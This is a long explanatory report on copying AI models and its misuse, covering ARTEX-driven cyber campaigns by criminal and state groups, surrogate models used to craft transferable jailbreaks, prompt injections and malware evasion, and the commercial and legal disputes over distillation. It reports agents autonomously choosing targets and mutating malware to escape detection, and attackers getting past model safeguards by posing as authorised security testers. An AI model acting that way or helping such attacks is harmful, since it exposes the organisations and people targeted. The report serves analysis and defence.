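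Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,608 ARTEX consoles publicly reachable over the internet, which is not the same as the number of attackers. In a similar survey, the scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines, about 650 of them in two blocks of identically configured hosting. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, only about a tenth of the 1,465 also ran other software that Censys classes as a threat. Neither survey includes consoles behind a firewall.

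Then the attacker has to get in, usually with stolen passwords or through systems the owner has not updated. In November, Kaspersky described a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The operators broke in by hand and waited two weeks before installing an AI agent, which helped them take over the network's administrator accounts within three to four days.

Skill still matters, particularly in judging whether an attack has worked. Check Point could read the full databases of ten badly configured ARTEX consoles. In one campaign, the operator set 292 goals related to stealing cryptocurrency, and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 security findings. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the campaign earned nothing, partly because the agents sometimes mistook a routine server reply for a successful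 theft. The iPhone operation collected more than 300 app-signing certificates, of which three were usable.

### Vapor Panda

On 29 October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike described a much more capable user of the same software in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The user was a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021 and had not previously seen using AI tools. Over 11 days starting on 17 October, a single ARTEX controller directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the targets included foreign ministries on several continents, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telephone companies.

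CrowdStrike confirmed post-exploitation activity (attackers at work inside the network) at nine organisations, where the attackers installed a backdoor, a hidden program that lets them return. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company gave the news site CyberScoop a much larger estimate. It judged with moderate confidence that roughly 70% of the targets, or about 140, were either confirmed victims or showed evidence of a successful intrusion. The nine organisations are less than 5% of the 200 targets. The true number of break-ins may well be higher, since a security company sees only some of its adversary's victims in detail, but the figure of 140 includes unconfirmed ones. A later article in The Vanguard USA left out this qualification and said that the group had breached about 140 targets.

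A human operator used DeepSeek for most of the work, alongside a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. He remained in charge, giving instructions in Chinese at decision points, and supplied material from earlier thefts. For an attack on a Greek government body, he gave the agent a 2022 export from its mail server containing security keys that the body had probably never changed. The agent used these keys to get in and read officials' mail, which saved the operator time.

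Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects this case with a breach of Greece's foreign ministry, which the head of the country's cybersecurity authority has blamed on a known Chinese group. CrowdStrike did not name the Greek victim, so the newspaper made the connection itself.

The group mainly gained speed and breadth. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. These figures overstate the advantage, because the agents work largely by trial and error and many of their attempts fail. Even so, CrowdStrike, quoted in The National Law Review, thinks the method probably lets one operator try more techniques on more targets at once than by hand.

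Nobody has established whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek privately. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may have cut its costs by running models in its own environment. But the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion, which would cost between $27 and $58 at the average price in Check Point's iPhone case. An espionage group could easily afford that. If Vapor Panda ran the model itself, it probably did so for secrecy.

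### Criminals who combine models

Weeks before the Vapor Panda campaign, somebody used ARTEX to attack several South Korean banks. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably an individual in China who wanted money. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but also used xAI's Grok and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The attacker took data from one bank's loan-enquiry service for brokers and another's mobile system for employees. The FBI estimates that the attacks on South Korean financial institutions affected about 67,000 people.

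CrowdStrike also examined four groups active between May and August. One worked in Chinese, one in Indonesian, one in Russian, and one in both Spanish and English. Each group left its AI systems exposed on public web servers. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a Wired article, says that the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models.

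The Spanish- and English-speaking group broke into at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Chinese-speaking group broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia, relying mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which it reached through a Chinese proxy service. It is unclear whether any of the four ran DeepSeek on their own machines.

All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by presenting the work as an authorised security test. Even the Indonesian-speaking group, the least skilled, got into several government domains. Meyers said none of the groups used new exploits or previously unknown flaws. They exploited ordinary security lapses at a speed and volume that AI made possible, almost always with older models.

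Finding Claude Code on an attacker's server does not by itself prove that the attacker used a Claude model, because the program can also run on other companies' models. The security company Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state operators who used DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands in attacks on targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan.

### A customer of DeepSeek's API

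Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who had connected DeepSeek to an agent program that he controlled through the messaging service Telegram. His configuration files show that he used DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own API and other Chinese models through Alibaba's. He reached Claude and GPT through a proxy service.

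DeepSeek chose targets, downloaded published attack code and tried to use it, apparently without further instructions. These autonomous attempts all failed because the targets lacked the settings the attacks required. Working manually, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

The agent also exposed him when he asked it over Telegram to share files. It opened his entire home directory to the internet, including his target lists and API keys.

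OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. DeepSeek could in principle have done the same, since the requests passed through its servers. If an attacker had run DeepSeek's weights on his own hardware, no provider could have filtered his requests or disabled his account, though he could still have exposed his own files.

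### Misusing the original

Several of the most damaging attacks did not use open-weight models. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies and gained access to 400 million records. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* reports that Claude Code generated and ran about three quarters of the commands used to control the compromised computers, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data. Claude repeatedly questioned the requests and asked for proof of authorisation, but the attacker eventually got round its safeguards.

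In its September report, Anthropic also described a Russian espionage operation that it connects with Midnight Blizzard, a group of state hackers. The operators used Claude throughout and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected their malicious programs, AI agents altered the programs until they escaped detection again. The operators took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

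Another case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands payment not to publish it. During several break-ins they also stole API keys for AI services, and they used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A politically motivated hacker in the same report also used stolen keys. Activity on a stolen key appears under a legitimate customer's name and is billed to that customer, but the developer can still see the requests, detect the misuse and cut off the key.

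Amazon found that ARTEX agents spent about a month, from 3 October, collecting API keys from badly protected AI applications. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents tested the keys and pooled the working ones to pay for more searching. The attackers had a free harness and could have downloaded a free model, but apparently found it easier to steal access to models that other people were paying for.

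It is unclear whether attackers use open-weight or closed models more. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos research group found mostly closed models. But the FBI said in a notice of 13 November that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX consoles controlled by attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI attributed the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models to their ability, their low cost and the lack of visible safeguards when users describe the work as a security test.

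Differences between the samples explain much of the disagreement. Talos studied records from machines running products such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini, so it was likely to find closed models. The FBI was describing users of one Chinese-made tool. Anthropic sees only the misuse of Claude. A careful attacker who runs a model on a private machine will probably appear in none of these samples, so the samples may understate private use.

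### What a copy adds

None of these reports shows that extraction gave a model the abilities an attacker used. Investigators can often identify the model from configuration files and recovered conversations, although TeamT5, the Taiwanese research company, told Bloomberg that this is not always possible (*China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, 2026). Identifying the model does not show where its skills came from. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek date from July 2026, after V4-Pro was released, so they cannot explain what it could do at release. Nobody has shown that they contributed to V4.1 Flash, the main model in the attacks on the banks. The US agencies say that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since 2024, but they have not traced any hacking skill to this distillation.

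Even if copying supplied some of these skills, the added harm would depend on how well the original model was guarded. An attacker who can get help from Claude Opus, whether by persuading it or by stealing an access key, gains little from a weaker imitation beyond privacy and a lower price. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied were in roughly this position, since they already had access to Claude.

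A copied model is more useful to attackers when the original is hard to misuse. On the ten consoles that Check Point examined, only Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards were seen to interfere, and the operator responded by switching to more permissive Chinese models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the period its September report covers, although it can report only the misuse it detects. An open-weight model with Fable's hacking skills would therefore give attackers a capability they do not seem to have now. But as developers guard their best models more tightly, good copies also become harder to make, as Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable showed.

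## Using a copy to find weaknesses in the original

An attacker can also copy a model to learn how to defeat it. The target might be a malware scanner, a bank's fraud detector or a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests. Each test on the original may alert its owner, but the attacker can run thousands of tests on a copy unobserved, then send the original only the inputs that worked on the copy. RAND describes copies used this way as "training ranges", and researchers call them surrogates.

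Nicolas Papernot and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2017 on image classifiers that companies offered over the internet. They trained a substitute model on a classifier's outputs, then altered images until the substitute misclassified them. The original classifier also misclassified most of these images.

### Measuring how well an attack transfers

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, give the usual formal version. The attacker starts with an input x, whose correct label is y, and looks for a change δ that makes the copy C as wrong as possible:

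maximise L(C(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L measures how wrong the copy's answer is, and ε limits the size of the change. An altered photograph should still look the same to a person, but altered malware must still run, which is harder to express as a limit on the size of the change.

Suppose an attacker alters 100 malicious files, and 60 of them fool the copy. The attacker sends those 60 to the original, and 24 get through:

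transfer rate = inputs that fool both / inputs that fool the copy = 24 / 60 = 40%

The copy's contribution also depends on how the other 40 files would have done. If 4 of them would have fooled the original, an attacker who sent all 100 would have succeeded with 28. Screening the files on the copy therefore raised the success rate from 28% to 40% and halved the failures that the owner might notice, from 72 to 36. Some papers use a different ratio. Alevcan and colleagues divide the original's overall error rate by the copy's, which here gives 28/60, or 47%.

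### Why the copy must share the original's mistakes

A surrogate needs fidelity, meaning agreement with the original, more than accuracy. If a bank's fraud detector wrongly approves a certain pattern of small refunds, a more accurate copy would flag the pattern, and an attacker searching that copy for gaps would miss the weakness. The copy's own mistakes also waste the attacker's effort, because inputs that exploit them fail against the original.

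Jagielski and colleagues tested the ideal case, in which a copy of a small neural network is functionally equivalent to the original. Every input that fooled one of these copies also fooled its original.

Similar test scores do not show that a copy is this close to the original. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of copying a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one with 1,000 queries. Two of the copies averaged about 61% on a set of benchmarks, but on a measure of how closely their answers resembled the original's, where 1 means identical text, one scored 0.34 and the other 0.07. The second copy was trained on bare answers extracted from the original's replies. The measure compares text, so it is only a rough guide to whether two models share weaknesses.

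Small specialised detectors are easier to copy closely than general models. A malware scanner gives one of two verdicts on one kind of input, so the copy has few ways to differ from it, and the attacker can check the match by counting how often the two agree. A language model, by contrast, can give a practically unlimited number of answers to questions on any subject.

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied the file scanners of 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and McAfee. On average, the copies gave the same verdict as the originals on 97.4% of test files. Accurate detectors often agree because both are right, which can explain only part of this result. One product, FProtect, classified only 66% of the files correctly, yet its copy agreed with it on 98%, so the copy had also learned FProtect's mistakes.

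### Malware detectors

Even so, the copies' verdicts were a poor guide for attackers. Yang and colleagues tested two existing methods for disguising malware, using only the copy's verdicts as feedback. The disguised files got past the real products 9% of the time with one method and 21% with the other.

The likely reason is that the 97.4% measures agreement on ordinary files. An attacker alters a file until the copy classifies it as harmless, and this search tends to end at unusual files that the copy gets wrong but the original gets right. The copy therefore has to match the original on the inputs an attacker would try, not just on average.

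The team had also trained its copies to predict which small parts of a file each product reacted to. Disguises based on these predictions succeeded 84% of the time. The three methods alter files in different ways, so the better information may not account for the whole improvement. Collecting that information took about 67 scans per malicious file and at least 8 million in total.

The researchers could run that many scans because they had the products on their own computer, with no limit on queries. A criminal who buys the same software can test malware on it directly and may not need a copy. A copy is more useful against a detector that runs on its owner's servers, where the owner can watch for suspicious tests. The study covered only file scanning, but commercial products may also monitor programs as they run.

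In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used seven Android malware detectors to measure how much transfer suffers when the surrogate is a poor match. They trained the surrogates on separate data rather than the targets' answers, so their results show what an attacker can achieve without extraction. In one version of the attack, the attacker took apps that had already fooled the surrogate and sent them to the target. In the other, a program learned from the surrogate how to choose alterations, then had up to 20 tries at the target for each app.

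| Difference between surrogate and target | Prepared apps that fooled the target | Success with up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Type of detector | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Features the detector looks at | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| All of these, and the training period | 41.3% | 73.0% |

All the detectors had caught every one of these apps before the alterations, so the target would not have missed them unaltered. A closer surrogate raised the success rate of prepared apps from 41.3% to 59.4%. Practising on the poorest surrogate and then making a few tries at the target achieved 73.0%. An attacker who can tolerate some failed attempts therefore has less need for a faithful copy, though each failure gives the owner a chance to notice.

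The averages also hide large differences between targets. When the surrogate and target differed in every respect, the prepared apps fooled one of the seven detectors only 4.2% of the time. An earlier paper, *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024), argued that evasive malware mostly fails to transfer between detectors, and that a majority vote among several detectors would stop much of it. The Android results are less reassuring, but most of the prepared apps still failed when the surrogate was a different type of detector from the target.

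Alevcan and colleagues found that up to 52.9% of the files they altered using a neural network fooled a different type of detector. That figure probably overstates the threat, because the detector already misclassified 11.8% of unaltered files and the researchers changed numerical descriptions of files rather than working malware. They also report a transfer score of up to 0.8. However, their published scores all imply that the altered files fooled the copy 66% of the time, whatever the size of the change, while they describe this rate as rising with larger changes.

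The most useful finding is that a one-step alteration transferred better to the original than a ten-step search, whose best result was 45.2%. A longer search can exploit quirks that only the copy has. The ten-step changes were also about a fifth smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

### Language models

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots. They used small open models to find strings of apparent nonsense that, when added to a forbidden request, made the models answer it. Many of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots, especially OpenAI's. They suggested that OpenAI's chatbots might have been more vulnerable because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which would make it a partial copy of ChatGPT.

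Nonsense strings now mostly fail against leading models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), researchers tuned such strings on a small Qwen model to hijack AI agents through material the agents read. The strings worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with roughly 22% to 36% on other Qwen models.

Attacks that use other kinds of wording succeed more often. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports a method that succeeded in 18.67% of attempts against GPT-5, while every earlier method in the comparison scored zero. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters worked 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. The papers used different attacks, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The target models date from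 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

None of these surrogates was known to be a copy of its target. Anthropic says Claude's reasoning helped train Qwen 3.5 and later versions, but the attackers practised on older Qwen models. The tests therefore do not show how well a deliberate copy of Claude would work as a surrogate.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether copying a model helps to find jailbreaks that work on it. They trained student models on teacher models' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, using three pairs of teacher and student from different families. After training, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher in all three pairs, both for a fixed collection of known jailbreaks and for new ones tuned on the student.

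The students also came to organise information more like their teachers. Angell and colleagues measured this by comparing which prompts each model treats as similar. In the largest pair, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

The smallest campaign that Anthropic described in February collected about three times as many answers as the students needed from their teacher. The researchers also never asked the teacher a dangerous question. A company that copies a model just to get a better office assistant could therefore end up with a useful surrogate by accident. But all the teachers were open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the experiment does not show how large the effect would be for a commercial model with protections around it.

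Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of four open models to explain why some nonsense strings transfer between models. They subtracted the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". A model is more likely to refuse a request that produces activity further along this direction. The strings that pushed activity strongly in the opposite direction transferred best. If two models represent harmful requests similarly, the same string may work on both.

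Attacks also transfer better from well-defended models to weaker ones than the reverse. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten a large Qwen model never worked on Opus. Ball and colleagues saw a similar imbalance between a Llama model and a less protected Qwen model.

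A distilled model can be a poor surrogate for finding jailbreaks because it often has weaker refusals than the original and lacks the provider's outer classifiers. A jailbreak that works on the copy may therefore fail on the original. Angell and colleagues mixed examples of the student models' (the copies') own refusals into the training data to preserve their safeguards. An intruder who wants a copy to help with hacking would prefer to remove the refusals, but that would make it a worse surrogate.

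A provider can also make an attacker's discoveries obsolete by updating its model. In tests for *Snare* (2026), a paper about defences, lightly retraining a model made nonsense strings tuned on the earlier version almost useless. Weaknesses in antivirus products lasted longer. Seven months and several updates after Yang and colleagues disguised their malware, its success rate had fallen by only about 7 percentage points.

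### Military and infrastructure systems

Armed forces and energy companies use specialised models to spot intruders in their networks, interpret sensor data and manage power grids. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the defence company Thales and four German universities consider what an enemy could do with copies of such models. They worry most that the enemy could develop and test ways of evading a detection system without touching the real one, so the defenders would have no warning before the operation began. If the model protects a power grid, a missed intrusion could have physical consequences.

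A faithful copy might also help an attacker learn about the original's training data. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) lists this among the attacks that often follow extraction.

Schwarzer and colleagues simulated extraction in a laboratory and did not report a real theft. A military model is harder to reach than a commercial one because an outsider can't buy access to its answers. The attacker would probably need a foothold in the network or a captured device first. Transfer rates also matter more, because a military unit may get only one attempt, while a criminal who sends malware to thousands of companies can accept a 40% success rate.

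### Documented cases

Proofpoint, an email security company, included its spam filter's scores in the headers of the messages it processed. Researchers at Silent Break Security, another security company, collected these scores and trained a copy of the filter on them. They then used the copy to write malicious emails that scored well enough to get past the live system. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* classifies the work as an exercise.

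The US standards agency NIST listed the weakness in the public catalogue of security flaws in March 2020 as CVE-2019-20634. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) points out that customers commonly used this filter with another scoring service. A copy of one component may therefore not predict what the whole product will do.

Stories also circulate online about criminals who copied a malware detector and then infected huge numbers of devices. The stories don't identify the detector or cite an investigation, and no such case can be confirmed. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that this has never happened, since investigators who find malware that evaded a scanner can't easily tell whether its author practised on a copy. But it is often simpler for attackers to keep altering a program until real security software stops detecting it, as AI agents did in the Russian espionage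 operation that Anthropic described.

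## Commercial uses of a copied model and the legal remedies

Most of the companies accused of copying American models sell AI services, so the most likely use of what they copied is commercial. The simplest way to profit is to improve a model the company already sells, as Alibaba allegedly did with three versions of Qwen. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs, and that SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation project and monitor the training. Hiding Claude's reasoning would not prevent companies from using it for this kind of engineering work.

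A company that spends less on development can also charge less. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are increasingly concerned that imitations could undercut them and draw customers away. Chinese models are cheaper, but copying may explain only a small part of the difference. The price of an answer depends heavily on the cost of running the model, which distillation lowers only if the copy is smaller or more efficient. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, adds that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and receive support from state investment funds and subsidised computing power.

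The two committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the programming tool Cursor) about American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot charge for every use, because other companies can also host it. But the committees say newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

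A smaller firm may want to reproduce a single product. OpenEvidence, an American company, runs an AI service that answers doctors' medical questions. In a lawsuit filed in February 2025, the company accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of using stolen credentials to access the service and using what it learned to build a "copycat". Pathway was allegedly seeking the system prompt, the standing instructions for how the model should behave in that product. Because a system prompt is text, a competitor who obtains one can use it without training a model.

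Proxy service operators can be paid twice for the same request, first by the customer and then by a laboratory that buys the saved exchange. According to Anthropic, the transcripts SenseTime bought came from people who had used Claude through apps or routing services that logged their conversations. This second income may help explain how an operator can sell a $100 subscription for $12.

A company can also skip the training and sell another firm's model as its own.

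### Customers' requests relayed to Claude

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to forward to Claude requests that customers had sent to Kimi, then returned Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Over one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests, most of them sent to Opus. They came from 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account relayed an average of fewer than six requests per day, compared with up to 850 at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, so these requests would not have made a typical account look unusually busy. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and recovered Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models.

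DeepSeek allegedly identified customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and sent some of their requests to Anthropic's Opus. Anthropic does not explain why DeepSeek would have chosen these customers, but programming is among the most valuable subjects for training, and a request from Claude Code would look normal when it reached Anthropic.

The relays sent customers' data to a foreign company the customers had not chosen. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, loaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working login details from several major Chinese companies.

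According to Anthropic, the requests DeepSeek relayed included the full specifications and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme. Other requests came from an IT operator handling data from a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry, and exposed working login details for a government database. DeepSeek also relayed requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. The system used national identity numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

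People outside China may also have had their data exposed. Many of the conversations that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed to Claude came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Hundreds of people were affected, and they wrote in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic found no indication that Xiaomi had exposed Americans' data.

All of this rests on Anthropic's own records, which can show what reached its servers but are weaker evidence of what customers had been told. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot informed its customers, and thinks DeepSeek's customers probably did not know. Its account also shows that its investigators read these customers' confidential material closely enough to describe it. They could hardly have investigated the relays otherwise, but it shows that the customers had lost control over who could read their material.

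*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented publicly by 22 September. Moonshot had denied copying in July, when it told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That denial did not address Anthropic's account of the relays, which Anthropic did not publish until September, and a model can have both a better architecture and copied training data.

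The Chinese government acted over possible data leaks rather than the copying. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was investigating both companies. It had summoned all seven companies that Anthropic named, but soon concentrated on these two. It sent officials to their offices to interview executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. Beijing feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States.

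Anthropic accuses Alibaba of by far the largest campaign, but the regulator did not focus on the company, probably because Anthropic does not accuse it of relaying customers' requests. The regulator can order a product off the market without going to court, but it had not decided on any penalty when Stan wrote. It has no obvious reason to help Anthropic, so its interest makes the allegation somewhat more credible but does not prove it.

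### What copying saves

The saving from copying can be written as

saving = D − (Q + C + T)

where D is the development cost the copier avoids, Q the cost of the queries, C the cost of cleaning the answers, and T the cost of training on them.

Q is the easiest to illustrate. Take the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, which were aimed at Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Suppose that each answer was 2,000 tokens long, or roughly 1,500 words, and that Alibaba paid $25 per million output tokens, the list price of Opus 4.6. Then

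151 million × 2,000 = 302 billion tokens

302,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $7.55 million

That is five cents per exchange, but the length is an assumption, and the true average could be much higher. Nathan Lambert's estimate for the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February works out to between 9,400 and 25,000 tokens per exchange, though that count may include the questions as well as the answers.

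| Assumed output tokens per exchange | Total output tokens | Cost at list price | Cost at 12% of list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76 billion | $1.9 million | $0.2 million |
| 2,000 | 302 billion | $7.6 million | $0.9 million |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | $37.8 million | $4.5 million |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | $94.4 million | $11.3 million |

The right-hand column applies the discount on that $12 subscription, which may not be available at this scale. The table also omits the cost of the text sent to Claude. Opus 4.6's list price for input was $5 per million tokens, so an average of 10,000 input tokens per request would add $7.55 million, less any discount for repeated text. That length is plausible for programming, where each request may include the earlier steps of the job. None of these figures is an estimate of what Alibaba paid, and an operator using stolen cards would have paid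 nothing.

The relays look even cheaper. If each of Moonshot's 300,000 requests produced 2,000 output tokens, they would have cost about $15,000 in total at list price, while Moonshot's own customers were paying for the service.

Q may already include some of the cleaning cost, C, because copiers also use the teacher model for cleaning. T varies enormously. Training the *s1* student on 1,000 examples took 7 chip-hours, but reinforcement learning on a leading model can take far more computing power.

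D is the hardest to estimate. It is not the cost of developing Claude, because Alibaba still had to pretrain Qwen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also distinguishes pretraining from post-training in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects limits on computing power to affect the pretraining of flagship models, and measures against distillation to affect mainly post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagships.

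D is therefore mostly what the laboratory would have spent to get equally good post-training data some other way. If it paid specialists $50 for each worked solution, a million solutions would cost $50 million, which is more than the whole campaign costs in all but the last row of the table. But if it could use a free open-weight model as the teacher, copying Claude would save it only the cost of making that model's answers as good as Claude's.

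Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If a free teacher model had been good enough, those safeguards should not have caused a delay. The source was anonymous, however, and did not say how much of the delay the safeguards had caused.

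### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure in the argument about cost comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The figure covers only V3's final training, and DeepSeek says in the report that it excludes earlier research and experiments. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3, and many people mistook the figure for R1's cost. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, for example, mentions a reported training cost of roughly $6 million for R1.

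In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of the data DeepSeek acquired through distillation. "True cost" could mean two things.

If DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out only what the company paid for the data, the omission is probably small. The agencies say that six Chinese companies together extracted billions of tokens. At $25 per million tokens, even 10 billion would have added only $250,000, or less than 5%, to DeepSeek's figure. Most of the models that the agencies list as DeepSeek's sources also came out too late to be used for the original V3, and the $5.6 million does not cover later versions.

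If "true cost" means what it would have cost to produce the same data without a stronger model, the omitted cost could be many times larger than $5.6 million. But by that definition, almost every AI developer's published costs are too low, because they all train on text that other people paid to write.

The agencies are right that the figure does not represent the full cost of building V3. However, they do not mention the earlier research that DeepSeek excluded, which probably cost more than any copied answers. They also say that distillation significantly shortens development and makes it cheaper, but they do not estimate either effect.

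### The charge of double standards

Beijing accuses Washington of condemning Chinese companies for what it accepts from American ones. Some American companies have made part of this argument too. In their July letter, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others called distillation an essential technique in an open-source tradition going back to the 1980s, according to Caixin Global (2026). They wanted the government to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions. On 10 August, Meta published the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and highlighted its use of distillation throughout training.

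American researchers have also trained models on answers from proprietary models, including in the Stanford-led Alpaca and *s1* projects. The researchers described this work openly, which suggests that American researchers saw training on another company's answers as normal, at least in small amounts. The House committees also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, which makes it harder to present the problem as purely foreign.

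A more serious objection, which Just Security acknowledges, is that the American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often in ways that may have broken rules. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

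Training on a model's answers is comparable to training on published text. American developers argue in court that they may train on published text without the writers' permission, even if the resulting model competes with those writers. It is hard to hold that view and also call training on a model's answers theft.

But the companies also object to how the copiers obtained the answers, and the American developers' own legal position does not help the copiers on that point. In the authors' case, the judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. By the same reasoning, a laboratory might be free to train on Claude's answers and still be liable for using stolen keys to get them.

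### What the owner can sue for

American companies have mostly lobbied instead of suing. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that this is because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a case. Fortune (2026) wrote that in February Anthropic had accused the three laboratories of violating "corporate law", but the statement it quoted mentions only Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

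Breach of contract is the most obvious claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models. But it is difficult to find a defendant who agreed to the terms. The customer on record may be a proxy operator using a false name, and a laboratory that buys transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have opened an account. Even against the right defendant, the model's owner would usually have to prove how much money it lost, and would then have trouble enforcing an American judgment in China.

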